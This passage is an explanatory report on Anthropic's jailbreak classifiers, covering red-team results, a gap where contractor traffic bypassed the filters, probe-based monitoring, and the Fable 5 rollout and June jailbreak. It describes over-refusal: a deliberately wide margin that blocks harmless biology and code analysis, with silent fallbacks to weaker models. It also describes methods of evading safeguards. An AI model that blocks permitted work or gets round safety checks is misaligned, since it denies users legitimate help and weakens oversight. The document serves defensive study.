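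The solution was an exchange classifier, which judges Claude's answer together with the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, as the input classifier did. While Claude is writing, it scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation so far. If a user of the cooking site has told Claude to call peanuts by another name, a classifier that reads only the recipe will miss them, but an exchange classifier also reads the message that set up the name. Llama Guard also judges replies in the context of the conversation, but only once they are finished.

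The researchers built the exchange classifier by giving their existing input classifier the answer as well as the prompt, and it worked without special training. One likely reason is that it had already been trained against coded communication, and the first lines of a disguised answer often resemble a code. The system stores and reuses the classifier's earlier computations so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch.

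### Four systems under attack

Cunningham and colleagues report human red teaming of four systems. The first has separate input and output classifiers, and the second has a single exchange classifier. The third and fourth also use an exchange classifier, but first run a check that takes less compute. That check is a smaller classifier in the third system and a linear probe in the fourth. Participants tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions, and the most they could earn ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns. The researchers define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

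| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | Four, at half the detail |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | One, at half the detail |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None at full detail in the bounty |
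| Linear probe, then exchange classifier and probe together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None, even at half the detail |

The researchers rank the fourth system as the most robust, but the numbers are too small to establish that. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 finds on average. If finds occur independently at a constant rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing one or none is

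e^−3.7 × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

Even if the fourth system were no better than the first, it would do this well about 12% of the time, or about 15% after allowing for uncertainty in the first system's rate. The evidence that it improves on the third system is weaker still. At the third system's rate, the fourth would have 1.7 finds on average, and it would have one or none almost half the time.

Pooling the three systems that use exchange classifiers gives a clearer result. Together they had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifiers would occur about 4% of the time. This is decent evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps, but it does little to show which of the three later systems is best.

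Discovery times don't establish the ranking either. The four attacks that got every question answered on the first system took an average of 27 self-reported hours to find, and the one on the second took 100. The only discovery on the fourth system took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues point out is longer than the quickest discovery on any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will tend to take less time than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

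The campaigns also differed in ways that affect the counts. For the third and fourth systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and raised the top reward. The samples and the higher reward should have helped the attackers, while the new questions could have been easier or harder. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so participants may have stopped reporting them, even though some would have counted as high-risk finds. Queries also no longer used up participants' credits, which could have encouraged more casual attempts and lowered the rate per query.

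The bounty also missed some universal jailbreaks of the third system. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red teamers working outside the bounty found them, with substantial effort and automated tools. They aren't among the five high-risk finds. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A well-equipped team may therefore be able to break a system even if a bounty turned up few jailbreaks. For the fourth system, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that no red teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak.

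### Traffic that bypassed the classifiers

All of these test results depend on the classifiers running. Cunningham and colleagues warn that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, and report finding some during development and red teaming. The 128 extra tokens in the first bounty were a small example of this.

Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026). As Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, nearly 80 times the number of queries in the four red-teaming campaigns combined.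 Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It switched off both blocking and the logging of flagged messages, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious conversations to review. This undermines Anthropic's second argument about the demo, that in real use it could watch for attackers and respond. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

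Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people had sent during the gap, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a commentary on the incident, manual checks of those 62 found no case in which an attacker had gained actionable help. This is reassuring about careless or open misuse but less so about careful attackers, because the scan, as Constantin describes it, covered what people wrote, and disguised requests are the most likely to look harmless without the model's answer.

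Mowshowitz recounts a second case from the risk report, in which a few contractors exploited a weakness to get an access key for Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and could then talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. Its main worry about the 133 million exchanges is that other, similar gaps may exist. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them instead.

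## What the protection costs in refused requests and computing power

A classifier sometimes blocks harmless requests, and it uses computing power on every request. Sharma and colleagues report that the CBRN prototype from the first bug bounty refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A later CBRN version, built with the improved training method, refused about 1.74%.

The chemical-weapons version refused even less. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant, but a true increase of zero is still implausible because a filter added on top of a model can only add refusals. If Claude alone would have answered all 19, the true increase is probably between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

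People who ask about chemistry are refused more often than average. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, a public set of real chatbot conversations. Claude refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in the much harder GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes seem to come partly from small models being too weak at advanced chemistry to identify what is dangerous.

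The chemical-weapons classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers based this estimate on Anthropic's public prices and a sample of real traffic. The average prompt in the sample had about 19,300 tokens, and the average answer had about 600. Because the two classifiers were the same size and generated almost no text, about 97% of the added cost came from the input classifier processing those long prompts.

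### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A false-positive rate of 0.38% sounds negligible, but attacks are rare. Suppose the cooking site receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attempts to get a peanut recipe. Its classifier catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly blocks 0.38% of everything else. It then blocks 95 attempts and about 3,800 harmless requests, so the share of blocked requests that are real attempts is

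95 / (95 + 3,800) ≈ 2.4%.

The site blocks 40 harmless requests for each jailbreak attempt it stops. If it cut the false-positive rate to 0.05%, it would still wrongly block about 500 requests a day, and jailbreak attempts would make up only 16% of what it blocks. Raising that share to half would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, or one in 10,000, which is roughly the proportion of requests that are attacks.

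These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever attacks are much rarer than false alarms. A single block is then weak evidence that a user means harm, and a developer can identify attackers more reliably by looking for users who trigger the classifier repeatedly.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt, made Anthropic's system harder to jailbreak but used 50% more computing power than the separate input and output classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only those it flags as suspicious to the full one.

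The small classifier costs about a third as much as the full one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the full classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

With a newer classifier model and some engineering improvements as well, the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier.

The small classifier's threshold can be low because a false alarm uses some computing power but doesn't itself cause a refusal. On the cooking site, the small classifier could pass every message that mentions nuts to the full classifier, which would then clear the mother's request for a substitute. The full classifier never checks an attack that the small one misses, so the researchers set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

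The small classifier uses about 77% of the cascade's computing power because it runs on all traffic. Escalating less traffic would therefore save little, so further savings had to come from making the screening itself more efficient.

### The linear probe

To write an answer, the guarded model already computes a long list of internal numbers, its activations, at every token. A linear probe reuses them. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

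z_t = W · a_t + b.

Here a_t holds the activations from all the model's layers at token t, W holds the weights, b is a constant, and z_t is the score, which is higher when the exchange looks more harmful. For a model with 27 billion parameters, computing the score takes well under a million arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

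Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the researchers average the score over the latest 16 tokens during training. In deployment, they use a running average that weights recent tokens more, because it requires storing only one number.

The probe's loss weights each position in an answer in proportion to e^s, where s is the averaged score there, so high-scoring positions count most. The weights add up to 1. If the probe gives a peanut recipe a score of −4 during its harmless opening and 3 once the peanuts appear, a position in the peanut passage counts e^7, or about 1,100, times as much as one in the opening. A mistaken score of 3 in a harmless recipe is weighted just as heavily, so training pushes it down hard. On Anthropic's test attacks, this loss worked better than the running-maximum loss that Sharma and colleagues had used for their output classifier.

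Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers. The probe missed around 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small classifier from the cascade and slightly more than the full one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe and the full classifier tended to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the best mix using the same test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but a plain average did nearly as well.

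In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a full exchange classifier. The decision on those exchanges rests on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Suppose the mother's question about satay sauce gets a score of 1 from the probe, which is enough to escalate it, and −3 from the classifier. The final score is −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.31. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so she gets her answer. A disguised peanut recipe that gets 2 from the probe and 1 from the classifier has a final score of 1.55, or a probability of about 0.82, and the system blocks it.

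The probe adds almost no computation, so nearly all of the system's added computation comes from running the full classifier on 5.5% of traffic. That is a drop from 0.43 for the earlier cascade to 0.055, or about eightfold, which matches what Cunningham and colleagues report. However, a probe's weights work only with the model whose activations it was trained on, whereas a developer can put a separate classifier like Llama Guard in front of any chatbot.

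### How large the savings are

Cunningham and colleagues give costs and refusal rates for all four systems in their red-teaming comparison:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the separate classifiers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 28% | 0.036% |
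| Linear probe, then exchange classifier and probe together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic advertises the last system as having an 87% lower refusal rate than the original classifiers, 0.05% instead of 0.38%, but the two figures come from different tests. The 0.38% comes from the chemical-weapons version, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the guarded model. The 0.05% comes from a system that covers all CBRN weapons, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. In the paper's table, the older design has a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. Two designs in the middle of the table that are easier to jailbreak refused slightly less than the final one, though the figures come from different weeks of traffic and small differences may not mean much.

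Anthropic also says the classifiers now add roughly 1% to the computing power needed, down from 23.7%. The 1% is relative to Claude Opus 4, which takes more computing power to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the baseline for the earlier figure, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage. The table is a better guide because it uses the same measure throughout, and it still shows a reduction by a factor of almost 29. The saving in computing power is therefore much better established than the reduction in refusals.

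### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Five months later, Anthropic deliberately accepted far more refusals. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model.

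When one of these classifiers flagged a request, the system told the user and sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic reported that these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That limit is a hundred times higher than 0.05% of traffic, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests.

Most of this was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. The cooking site could do the same by blocking all nut recipes instead of only peanut ones. That would annoy people who want almond cake, but a user who found a small gap in the filter would probably get a cashew recipe rather than a peanut one. Anthropic likewise expects most jailbreaks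 of Fable 5 to reach only the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it.

The margin covered nearly all of biology. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough, partly because Mythos-class models had become good at real laboratory problems. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

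Security researchers quickly complained that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. Anthropic acknowledged within days that many users found the safeguards too broad.

Organisations that test AI models couldn't always tell which model they were testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results. When Anthropic's coding tool fell back to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Developers who used the programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and the team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about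 35%.

The effect on scores depended on the subject. Vals AI, another tester, scored Fable 5 at 93% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but at 56% when every refusal counted as a failure, so the classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's score by only 0.2 points. People who never worked on biology or security would hardly notice the safeguards, but biologists were paying for Fable 5 and in practice getting answers from Opus 4.8.

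### The June bypass

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department used national security export controls to impose the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

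The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, the government reportedly saw the jailbreak as a way to reach Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and the White House worried about China's access to the model. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the concern.

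Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing special. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that the same standard would halt practically every new release in the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

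Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much older model. This is strong evidence that Amazon's results gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that works on easy targets might also work on harder ones. Anthropic considers the technique too narrow for that, but it has an obvious interest in the answer, and outsiders can't check the claim from the published account.

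Other testers had found the safeguards strong but not unbreakable. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreak techniques with single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which seems inconsistent with the order from the same department.

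The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier will block others. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more, but programmers make so many of these requests that even a small increase would affect a lot of people.

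### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | it gives even experts much more than existing tools do |
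| Breadth | the same technique works for many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | it works within a try or two, with little skill |
| Discoverability | the technique is already widely known |

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain and breadth. An official who believed it gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities would score it high on both, so the criteria clarify the disagreement but don't settle it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The June draft has no rule for combining the four scores, and it doesn't specify when a company should withdraw a model, the question the two sides had disagreed about.

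### Narrowing the filters

In August, Anthropic reduced the biology refusals by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly get through.

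A large percentage drop was easier to achieve than it would have been for the January system, because the original filter blocked almost all biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, by then to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use Fable 5 for their work. A better classifier may not solve this, because the harmless and harmful versions of a request can be identical. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic instead runs programmes that verify researchers and give them looser safeguards.

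Refusals fell again in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before.

Anthropic could instead have held Fable 5 back until its filters were more precise. In August the company defended its choice, saying that waiting would have delayed access by weeks or months. By the end of November its chief executive was arguing for slower AI development in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training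 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei also revealed a training delay.
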